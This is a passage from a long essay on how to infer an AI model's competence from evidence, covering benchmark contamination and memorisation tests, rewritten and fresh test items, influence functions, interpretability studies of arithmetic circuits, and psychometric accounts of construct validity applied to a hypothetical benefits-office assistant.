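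An auditor can also try to make the model recite the test. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 study which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset of causes and effects. They describe the usual check, which is to supply part of an answer and see whether the model completes it. A variant hides one option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), leading commercial models restore missing options from the benchmark MMLU far more often than chance. But some options are easy to guess from the others, so the fair comparison is with the model's performance on similar questions it has never seen.

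OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a more aggressive test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, each with a programmer's original repair. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problems and repairs and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem, varying its approach. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced repairs or the code around them in detail. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and repair for one problem, including the line numbers.

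Passing can require such recall. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release history. A programmer who didn't know that history could have fixed the fault and still failed the tests.

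Reciting a distinctive passage from a test item is strong evidence that a model was exposed to it in training. But a model can learn from an item without being able to repeat it, so failing to recite one is only weak evidence against exposure. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probing found fewer and milder cases of exposure. It later reported that pass rates on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The rise alone can't show how much of the improvement came from exposure.

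### Rewriting the items

An evaluator who can't see the training data can still check for memorisation by changing the test. The reasoning is that small changes to a memorised text disrupt the model's recall of it. In *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), for example, GPT-4o's completions of a Shakespeare poem got abruptly worse when the researchers garbled the text slightly, while its completions of a recent BBC article got worse gradually.

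Rewriting test items can also expose shortcuts, which are rules that work on the usual items for the wrong reason. In the classic case, BERT inferred that one sentence followed from another because they shared words. McCoy and colleagues exposed this in 2019 with items on which the shortcut fails. Paraphrasing the old items would not have revealed it if the paired sentences still shared words. Searching the training text for copies wouldn't have revealed it either, because BERT hadn't memorised the answers.

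GSM-Symbolic (2024) is the best-known study that tests language models on rewritten problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as a sign that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the models, using statistics that account for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. For five of the eight, the change was also not significant under any of four other prompt formats. These were small or older models, so the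 reanalysis provides little evidence about current ones, but it considerably weakens the original conclusion.

A model may score lower on rewritten problems for reasons unrelated to memorization. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that reordering the clauses of computer-generated logic problems was enough to change models' results significantly, and that shuffling the clauses improved results for one kind of problem.

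A stable score after rewriting doesn't prove that a test is clean either. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. He trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. He then compared the copies on every task:

effect = average of (accuracy of the copy that saw the fact − accuracy of the copy that did not).

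Untaught copies of the models scored about 25 percent, which is what guessing would produce. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. It still added 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded, and 2.8 to 5.6 when their structure was changed too. Evaluators can't subtract these figures from other scores, because Singh repeated each fact 32 times in training and made the tasks impossible to solve without that fact.

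### Fresh items and changed rules

The evaluator can avoid exact copies by writing fresh questions after the model's training has ended. The evaluator follows the same procedure as for the old questions and checks that the new ones are equally hard, for example by giving both sets to clerks who have seen neither. Suppose the benefits assistant scores 94 percent on the vendor's 500 old questions and 88 percent on 200 fresh ones. The gap is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the old questions probably overstate the assistant's accuracy, but perhaps only slightly. The two sets are difficult to match, since clerks might not notice that one has larger numbers. A fresh question about a common problem may also still have near copies in the training data.

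Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, graded chess positions by how familiar they were likely to be, so that they didn't need to know the training data. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. They made less familiar ones by playing 20 random moves from the starting position, and very unfamiliar ones by scattering pieces over the board. They asked each model for the best move in 500 positions of each kind.

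| Illegal moves, at the lowest reasoning setting | Familiar | Less familiar | Very unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The rules about legal moves are the same in every position, so a system that applied them reliably shouldn't break them more often on a strange board. But scattered pieces may make the board harder to read from text, and the researchers had no human players for comparison. They also counted unreadable answers, which were 14.4 percent of Claude's total, as illegal, although the pattern held when they scored the moves in another notation. Giving GPT-5 a moderate amount of reasoning reduced its average loss per move by 72 percent across all positions, but on the strangest boards it still lost about the value of a bishop per move. The results cover only these models under those settings, and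 newer models may play better.

Changing the rules of a familiar task is a sharper test. The evaluator states the new rule in the prompt and picks items where the old and new rules give different answers. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 35 is 62, but in base nine, which has no digit 9, it is 63. A model that answers 62 has probably followed the usual rule. Before drawing a conclusion, the evaluator should check separately that the model has understood the change, in this case by asking it to count to twenty in base nine.

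Changing a rule in a familiar task tests a model without access to its training data. Success is good evidence that the model has a procedure that extends beyond the familiar version, unless the changed version was also common in training. Failure is harder to interpret, because the new rule may require an extra skill. Webb and colleagues raised this objection when models did worse on letter-pattern problems that used a shuffled alphabet.

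### Practising for the kind of test

A model can do well on a test because its training included many tasks in the same format, even if no test item leaked into the training data. In 2024 Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called this "training on the test task". They gave every model the same relevant training before testing it, and much of the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones disappeared.

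Suitable practice material is hard to find for many tests, so Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained models on the test questions themselves, using almost none of the answers. They first trained each model on a single question with its answer. The model then answered each of the other questions several times, and they rewarded answers that matched its most common one. Before this practice, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had tuned for mathematics beat the original by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap nearly vanished, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead.

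To check whether the models had simply learned the test, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores were almost the same. The training may still have taught the original model something instead of revealing what it could already do, but Harding and Sharadin's argument about fine-tuning favours the second reading because the amount of training was small.

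Unfamiliar formats can also hide competence. On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, models that scored poorly at first became about as accurate as doctors after practice with the format. But a hospital that deploys a model without this practice will get the lower accuracy.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

Finding a document in the training data doesn't show that it affected the answer. The direct way to find out is to train the model twice, with and without the document, as Singh did with small additions to existing models. That is far too expensive to repeat for every document behind a large model, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function. Let L(q) be the model's error on a question q, L(d) its error on a training document d, and n the number of training documents. Removing d would change the error on q by roughly

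(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

Each gradient, ∇L, lists how the error changes when one nudges each weight. H describes how the gradient of the total training error changes as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for that. A large positive result means that the document helped. If we ignore the correction and suppose that the model has only two weights, a question with gradient (2, 1) and a document with gradient (3, 0) give 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6, so the document helped. For the same question, a document with gradient (−1, 2) gives 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, so it did not help.

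If one document containing the exact answer dominates the list for the March appeal, the assistant probably memorised it. If hundreds of worked examples about other deadlines each contribute a little, the assistant more likely relied on a general procedure. For large models the calculation needs further approximations, so the ranking is uncertain. The calculation also requires both the weights and the training text, so outsiders can't do it if the training set is secret, and the vendor would need the model developer's cooperation.

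### Whether memorised success is a competence

Harding and Sharadin think that a model that repeats its training data, like Kevin at the auctioneer's, lacks the general ability but has a deployment-specific one as long as it never meets an unseen case. They also think it fair to say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase in existence. That seems right for closed tasks. An assistant that has memorised the addresses of all the town's offices can give them out without needing to derive them.

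Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers could put all common tasks into the training data, so it wouldn't matter much whether models cope with unfamiliar ones. They agree that the objection has some force, but reply that developers should then say that they are doing this, and that even perfect interpolation between known cases might not be an adequate substitute for coping with unfamiliar ones.

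A model can also memorise facts without being able to chain them together reliably. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), two models learned to recall more than 95 percent of a set of new facts. On questions that required chaining one fact to another, they were right at most 10 percent of the time in later training, compared with 93 to 96 percent on questions about the intersection of facts. Answering a tenant's question often requires a chain, from her circumstances to the benefit and from the benefit to its deadline.

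Now suppose the law changes and tenants have 45 days to appeal instead of 30. Of the office's 200 appeal letters, 140 arrived within 30 days of the decision, 20 between day 31 and day 45, and 40 later. An assistant that had memorised the old answers to all 200 would have been right every time under the old law. Under the new law it is still right about 180, or 90 percent, but it wrongly tells the 20 tenants whom the change was meant to help that they are too late.

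The wording of those 20 letters may match the training data exactly, but their correct answers are new. The assistant's deployment-specific ability ends on the day the law changes, although nothing inside the assistant has changed. Yetman, writing about internal representations, counts behaviour as robust only if it would withstand small changes in circumstances, including changes that never occur. By that standard, the assistant's success was never robust. Harding and Sharadin's account fits the old situation better, since the replies were correct, but the claim should have included the condition "while the present rules are in force". With that condition, the claim is of little use to Samir, who has a three-year contract to think about.

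The assistant could get all 20 wrong without having memorised its answers. It might have learned a sound procedure for deadlines along with the old figure of 30 days, or its search tool might have fetched last year's regulation. The office can check by pasting the new regulation into the prompt. An assistant that can apply a deadline should then change those 20 answers and keep the other 180. The office can also run this test before the law changes, using an imaginary limit of 37 days and letters that arrived between day 31 and day 37.

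## What the weights show about a competence

Someone with access to the benefits assistant's weights could look at how it reaches its answers. Suppose it calculates for one tenant that 37 days passed between a decision on 3 March and an appeal on 9 April, and for another that a rent rise from 640 to 695 is 55 a month. If the same part of the network did both subtractions, it is natural to count them as successes of one competence. The argument for this has four premises.

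1. A competence is a standing capacity, so its successes must have an explanation in something that lasts from one occasion to the next.
2. What lasts in a language model is its weights, and on each occasion some part of the network does most of the work. That part and its way of working are the mechanism.
3. Two successes with the same mechanism have the same explanation.
4. Successes belong to one competence if, and only if, they have the same explanation.

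It follows that two successes belong to one competence if and only if the same mechanism produced them. Like Lyons's typing by algorithm, this rule would let evaluators group cases without appealing to anyone's purposes. Harding and Sharadin's account permits it because they allow a test's success condition to apply to a model's internal states as well as to its output. Yetman illustrates the appeal of a single explanation with a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under varying conditions. A physical account of its movements would differ each time, but its goal and its sense of where things are explain all the successes.

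The fourth premise is the weakest. It implies that a shared mechanism makes one competence and that different mechanisms make different competences, and either claim could be false.

### How researchers find a mechanism

Most language models consist mainly of attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each place. An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, called its activation, that depends on the text. A circuit is a small set of parts that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on a task.

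Researchers often begin by training a simple program to read the answer off the activations. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, could do this reliably for sums in Llama3-8B only at the end of the prompt, from layer 16 onwards. But a model may not use all the information in its activations. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to navigate.

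To find out what the model uses, researchers change an activation and see whether the answer changes as they predicted. Nikankin and colleagues gave the model "226 − 68 =" but replaced one part's activation with the one it had on "21 + 17 =". If that part matters, the model should move away from 158 and towards 38. They measured the effect as

E = ½ · [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)],

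where P is an answer's probability before the change and P\* its probability afterwards. If the change halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and triples that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, E is 1.5. A part with no influence scores zero.

They then kept the most influential parts and set all the others to their average activations. This circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the model with every part averaged and 1 is the intact model. They calculated the score only on sums that the model gets right, so we can't learn from it how the model goes wrong. Other methods have different limitations. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, follows the steps of a computation in a more readable replacement model that only approximates parts of the real one.

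### Three accounts of addition

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough for correct arithmetic, and that most of these neurons follow simple partial rules. One activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Together, all three neurons would raise the score of only one number, 158. The researchers matched 91 percent of the important neurons to rules of this sort and called the result a "bag of heuristics", which they regard as neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

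The second account is about how models encode numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. On the 10-step circle each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Together they make 540 degrees, which is 180 after a full turn. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. A network can combine two such positions by multiplying and adding, because

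cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same method in a small network trained on modular addition, where totals wrap around as hours do on a clock.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their account by replacing the activations for a number with values calculated from the line and circles. For addition, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they restored the real activations. For multiplying by 1.5, the calculated values raised the score by 5.16 points, compared with 7.86 for the real activations, and a generic statistical summary of the activations raised it by more than the calculated values did. Models may therefore use further structure for other operations.

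On the third account, a model computes the rough size of a total separately from its exact remainders, such as whether it is odd or even. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, attribute the rough size mainly to MLP layers and the remainders mainly to attention layers. For 47 + 38, one path might place the answer in the eighties while another determines that it ends in 5.

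These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that favours results ending in 8 follows a partial rule, but because it responds once every ten numbers, it could also be part of a periodic code. The accounts disagree mainly about whether the parts add up to an algorithm, even though Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as still an open problem.

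For Harding and Sharadin, a rule of thumb that is right in every case can amount to the ability itself. By that standard, rotating circles counts as adding, and so does a set of partial rules if together they pick out the right total for every pair of numbers. In practice, GPT-J got 80.5 percent of sums of numbers below 100 right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 percent, so even a claim about a mechanism has to state a range of numbers and a success rate. The studies used small numbers and made the models answer at once, so they don't explain how a larger model adds twelve-digit numbers by writing out the steps.

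### The same parts in different tasks

The best evidence for grouping successes by mechanism comes from arithmetic problems posed in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in code or words but failed on it in symbols, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying randomly chosen neurons' activations corrected almost none.

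This suggests that the assistant would use much the same neurons for "695 − 640" and for a tenant's story about her rent. But the copied activations came from a run that had already reached the right answer, so they may have supplied the answer without fixing the original fault, which could lie earlier, in how the model reads the problem. The researchers examined only the later MLP layers, and cite a study in which the attention heads that gather the numbers for a simple sum were not enough for word problems or code.

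*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. The models used similar circuits to work out "2 \* 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a rather different one to spell out "2 \* 1 + 3" in words. The circuits therefore depended more on the ability required than on the wording. Circuits for arithmetic also did poorly on grammar, and vice versa. However, the circuit for saying which part of an expression to calculate first was different from the one that did the calculation, though a teacher would probably count both as arithmetic.

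Knowledge of language divides even less neatly. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that circuits for tasks about linguistic form overlapped no more with one another than with circuits for other tasks. If different mechanisms always meant different competences, a model could not have a single competence in English.

Whether two tasks share a mechanism also depends on the size of the parts that researchers compare. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They searched once at the level of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and once at the level of single neurons.

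| | Heads and whole blocks | Single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's examples (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost on a task when researchers disable its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Addition and science questions look like one competence when compared by the large parts of the model they use, but two additions may hardly look like the same task when compared by single neurons. A bag of partial rules would produce roughly this result, since a neuron for results between 150 and 180 plays no part in 12 + 9. The overlap between circuits also depends on the method used to find them. For circuits of large parts, two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave an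 overlap of 0.56.

Shared parts may also do work that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 large parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One was an attention head that mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Disabling a part like this could disrupt two tasks even if the model does them in different ways. To show that two successes have one explanation, researchers would have to show that the shared part does the same thing in both.

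Conversely, one task can involve several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) told models which objects were in which boxes and then asked what one box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Across four tasks and three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

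A high score for a circuit doesn't rule out such a mixture. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mix of sums and box questions, and found one that scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. But circuits found on either task alone failed almost completely on the other.

A model that answers reliably about both the first box and the eighth seems to have one competence, not two. Similarly, a clerk who counts short periods on her fingers and long ones on a calendar has one competence at working out deadlines. So the "only if" in the fourth premise is too strong. The "if" is more plausible, provided that the shared mechanism plays the same role in both cases and isn't general machinery.

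Mechanisms are still evidence about how far test results can be pooled. If short and long periods depend on different circuits, the office should test both, because success on one is weaker evidence about the other. The office would need the vendor's help, and probably the model developer's, to find out whether the circuits differ.

### What a little further training brings out

An evaluator can also learn about the weights by training the model slightly further. Suppose the vendor tunes the model on 50 letters, and it then handles a kind of letter it used to get wrong. The original weights plausibly held most of the skill, although Harding and Sharadin would count the tuned model as a new one.

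The 50 letters might have taught the model the skill, but the amount of data limits how much they could have taught. Fifty labels of "late" or "in time" carry at most 50 bits, or 50 yes-or-no choices. Picking one number between 1 and 64 takes only six bits, so the labels could easily have taught the model that the limit is now 45 days, but they could not have supplied separate answers to 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The text of the letters also carries information, so evaluators should also test the tuned model on cases that the letters don't cover.

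The amount of computation also matters, because repeated passes over the same letters can change the weights a great deal without adding new labels. The evaluator can compare the tuned model with an untrained network of the same design, given the same data and the same number of passes. If that network does as well as the tuned model, the evaluator has no reason to credit the original weights with the result. The evaluator could also train the original model on an equally simple made-up rule, such as a time limit that depends on the first letter of the tenant's surname. If the model learns that rule just as quickly, its speed in learning the real rule is not evidence that the original weights already encoded it.

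Zhou and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for addition. Networks they trained from scratch to add learned only the approximate path and were less accurate. Giving an untrained network the number codes from a model already trained on text corrected this shortfall. Training on sums was therefore not enough to produce the exact path, which depended on codes learned earlier. However, a model may have these codes, and so be ready to learn addition, but still be unable to add.

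### The planetary-orbit test

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used further training to test whether a model had acquired a law of nature. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

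Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from their geometric shapes. Isaac Newton's later law explains them by a force,

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had acquired this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict forces. The researchers gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

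They then trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had software search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When the software was run on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

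The test may have been harder than it looks, because a planet's acceleration hardly depends on its own mass. Its path therefore reveals little about that mass, which the network needs to get the size of the force right. But this can't explain why the formulas left out distance, since the data included the positions. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. Still, failure after light training is weaker evidence than success, because the network might contain the law in a form that this training didn't reach. The network can predict orbits, but so far there is no good evidence that it has learned gravity.

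The researchers found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. The moves the networks ranked highest were legal at least about 90 percent of the time, which suggests that they track the board. But when the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places while still getting the set of legal next moves right. The network had recovered enough of the board to play legally, so on a test of legal moves alone it would score the same as a network that represented every piece's position correctly.

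## From test scores to a named competence

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have mostly explained narrow skills, such as adding two numbers. For a broad competence such as reasoning, evaluators usually have only test scores. Suppose the vendor of the benefits assistant advertises its model as "good at reasoning" because the model got 83 percent of 500 multiple-choice questions right. Each question contains a few rules and a tenant's circumstances, and the model has to choose which of four conclusions follows.

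In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide the reasoning from a score to a claim like this into separate inferences, each with its own conditions. The table applies three of these inferences to the vendor's claim.

| Inference | What must be true | How it could fail here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalization: from these 500 questions to all questions of the same kind | The questions are a fair sample, there are enough of them, and the model hasn't seen them before | The writers used only short rules |
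| Extrapolation: from this kind of question to other tests of reasoning | Success rates stay about the same when the format, subject or scoring rule changes | The model can pick the right conclusion from a list but can't write it unaided |
| Conceptualization: from tests of reasoning to reasoning itself | The tests cover what people mean by reasoning, and the scores reflect it | No question requires the model to notice that a fact is missing |

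Sampling error comes from which questions happened to be on the test. It arises only in the first step, so adding questions can't fix problems in the other two.

### From 500 questions to all questions like them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a statistical treatment of this step, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, how well it would do on all potential questions similar to them. The vendor's 83 percent is an estimate of both, but its margin of error can be different for each.

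If the questions are an independent random sample, the 95 percent margin for generalized accuracy is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For 83 percent of 500 questions, that is 3.3 percentage points. With 50,000 questions it would be 0.3.

For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83 percent, but the margin for generalized accuracy stays at 3.3 points however often the evaluator repeats the test. If the model instead has an 83 percent chance of getting each question right, running the test ten times would reduce both margins to about 1 point.

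Real tests fall between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, describes two tests, one of word problems about small tables and one of judging whether logical arguments are valid. A set of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on each. The models were more consistent across repeated runs of the same table problem than of the same argument, but their success varied more from one table problem to the next. To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, an evaluator would therefore gain more from new questions on the first test, and more from repeated runs on the second.

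Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks. They recommend a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It needs more assumptions than a simple average but can give narrower margins of error. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the test) but not in generalized accuracy (on the wider range of questions the test represents). A ranking that is right for the test questions can therefore be unreliable for new ones.

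The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. If the vendor wrote ten questions about each of 50 tenants, a model that misreads one tenant's circumstances may get several of them wrong. A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per tenant and ρ is the correlation between results for the same tenant. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 500 questions give about as much information as 135 independent ones, and the margin grows to 6.3 points. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a report for Anthropic in which Evan Miller recommends publishing error bars and accounts for such groups of related questions.

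A margin of error doesn't account for a biased sample or for a model having already seen the questions. If the question writers avoided long rules, another 5,000 questions from them would narrow the margin but leave the score misleading. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent models from seeing them beforehand. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST started a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models on blind test data.

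### From one test to other tests

Suppose an evaluator removes the four options and asks the model to write the conclusion itself, and its score drops from 83 percent to 61 percent. Lucky guesses explain part of the drop. If the model picks at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 83 percent means that it knew about 77 percent of the answers, so guessing accounts for about 6 points. The other 16 points need another explanation. Each score has some sampling error, but the gap would remain even with a million questions in each format.

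The history of ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, gives an idea of how well scores carry over to new data. Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set in 2019, following the original procedure for collecting images. Successful models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image collections produced the same pattern of large drops and stable rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which model classifies images better, but poor evidence of how often a model will be right elsewhere. Reliable rankings are enough for a research field to track its progress, but they don't help the benefits office, which needs to know how many letters will contain errors.

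*Beyond Scores* (2026) used results on one mathematics benchmark to predict which questions each of 41 language models would get right on another. Across six pairings of benchmarks, the mean AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. The AUC is the chance that the method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The results support extrapolation from one mathematics test to another. But the AUC depends only on how the method ranks the questions, so it could be high even if the model's overall success rate fell sharply on the second benchmark.

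### Three accounts of construct validity

Even if a model scored steadily on every available test, the tests might not measure reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka show how a scoring rule alone can stop a test from measuring what it is meant to measure. ImageNet's main rule let a program name five categories and gave full marks if one matched the official label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the list "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as correct, while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer and several things visible in the street counted as wrong.

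Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to observable things. Their example is a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition.

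Researchers now call the first kind of result convergent evidence, because measures of related things agree, and the second discriminant evidence, because measures of unrelated things don't. Such correlations can also set rough limits on how much of a test's variation comes from the construct, since the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is unrelated to creativity as the researchers define it. Then at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant, so at most 84 percent is relevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36 percent.

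Under this account, a benchmark maker has to write down which other scores should rise with the new one and which should not, and then test many models on all of them. Noise can make the results misleading. If two abilities have a true correlation r, the correlation between their test scores will be about

r · √(R₁ · R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the tests' reliabilities, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. With r = 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation is only 0.52. A short, noisy test could therefore seem to measure something distinctive. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticises methods that infer capabilities from model size for ignoring this kind of measurement error.

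A more practical objection, raised by Schimmack in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, is that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. Cronbach and Meehl themselves admit that when an expected correlation fails to appear, researchers cannot tell from that result alone whether the fault lies in either test or in the theory.

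The second account, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treats validity as a property of what people take scores to mean, not of the test itself. Messick describes two main threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, as the vendor's does if it never requires the model to notice a missing fact. Or its scores may depend on something outside the construct, such as an unusually complicated answer format that makes the questions too hard, or clues in the wording that make them too easy. People can disagree about what lies outside the construct. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader construct such as "mathematical power". The dispute over letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet was likewise about whether counting was part of the ability being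 tested.

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane turns this approach into a procedure. The tester writes out the argument that leads from the responses to the interpretation and use of the scores, then checks whether each assumption is plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka build on Kane and add that researchers should narrow any claim the evidence doesn't support. The vendor would probably have to narrow its claim from "good at reasoning" to something like "usually picks the right conclusion when the rules are short and the options are given".

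Their scheme also separates a claim about a score from a decision based on it. A decision requires a rule that takes account of the benefits and drawbacks, treats groups fairly and has no bad side effects on the wider system. The model might reason well on average and still be unfit to write letters that nobody checks if its errors mostly affect tenants with limited English.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), objects that Messick's tradition uses "validity" for two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it. Freiesleben and Zezulka reduce the confusion by setting separate conditions for each. A harder problem for them is that a score must carry over to all "relevant" alternative tests, and the scope of the claim determines which tests are relevant. A vendor can therefore make its claim easier to support by describing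 the task narrowly, which is the generality problem again.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler requirement, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This view is appealing in cases like that of Clever Hans, where no ability at arithmetic caused the correct answers.

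A benchmark maker who accepts this account must show that something in the models can properly be called "reasoning" and that more of it produces higher scores. Researchers can partly show this for addition by changing activations and watching the answer change, but they have nothing comparable for reasoning in general. Even a correct causal explanation of why some models outscore others may not apply to each model. In an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues warn that explanations of differences between people don't automatically apply to each person. Reasoning ability might explain most of the differences in scores across a hundred models, even if the one model that the benefits office buys got its score from memorised questions. Correlations in a network may also fail to apply to each model.

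### The case for networks

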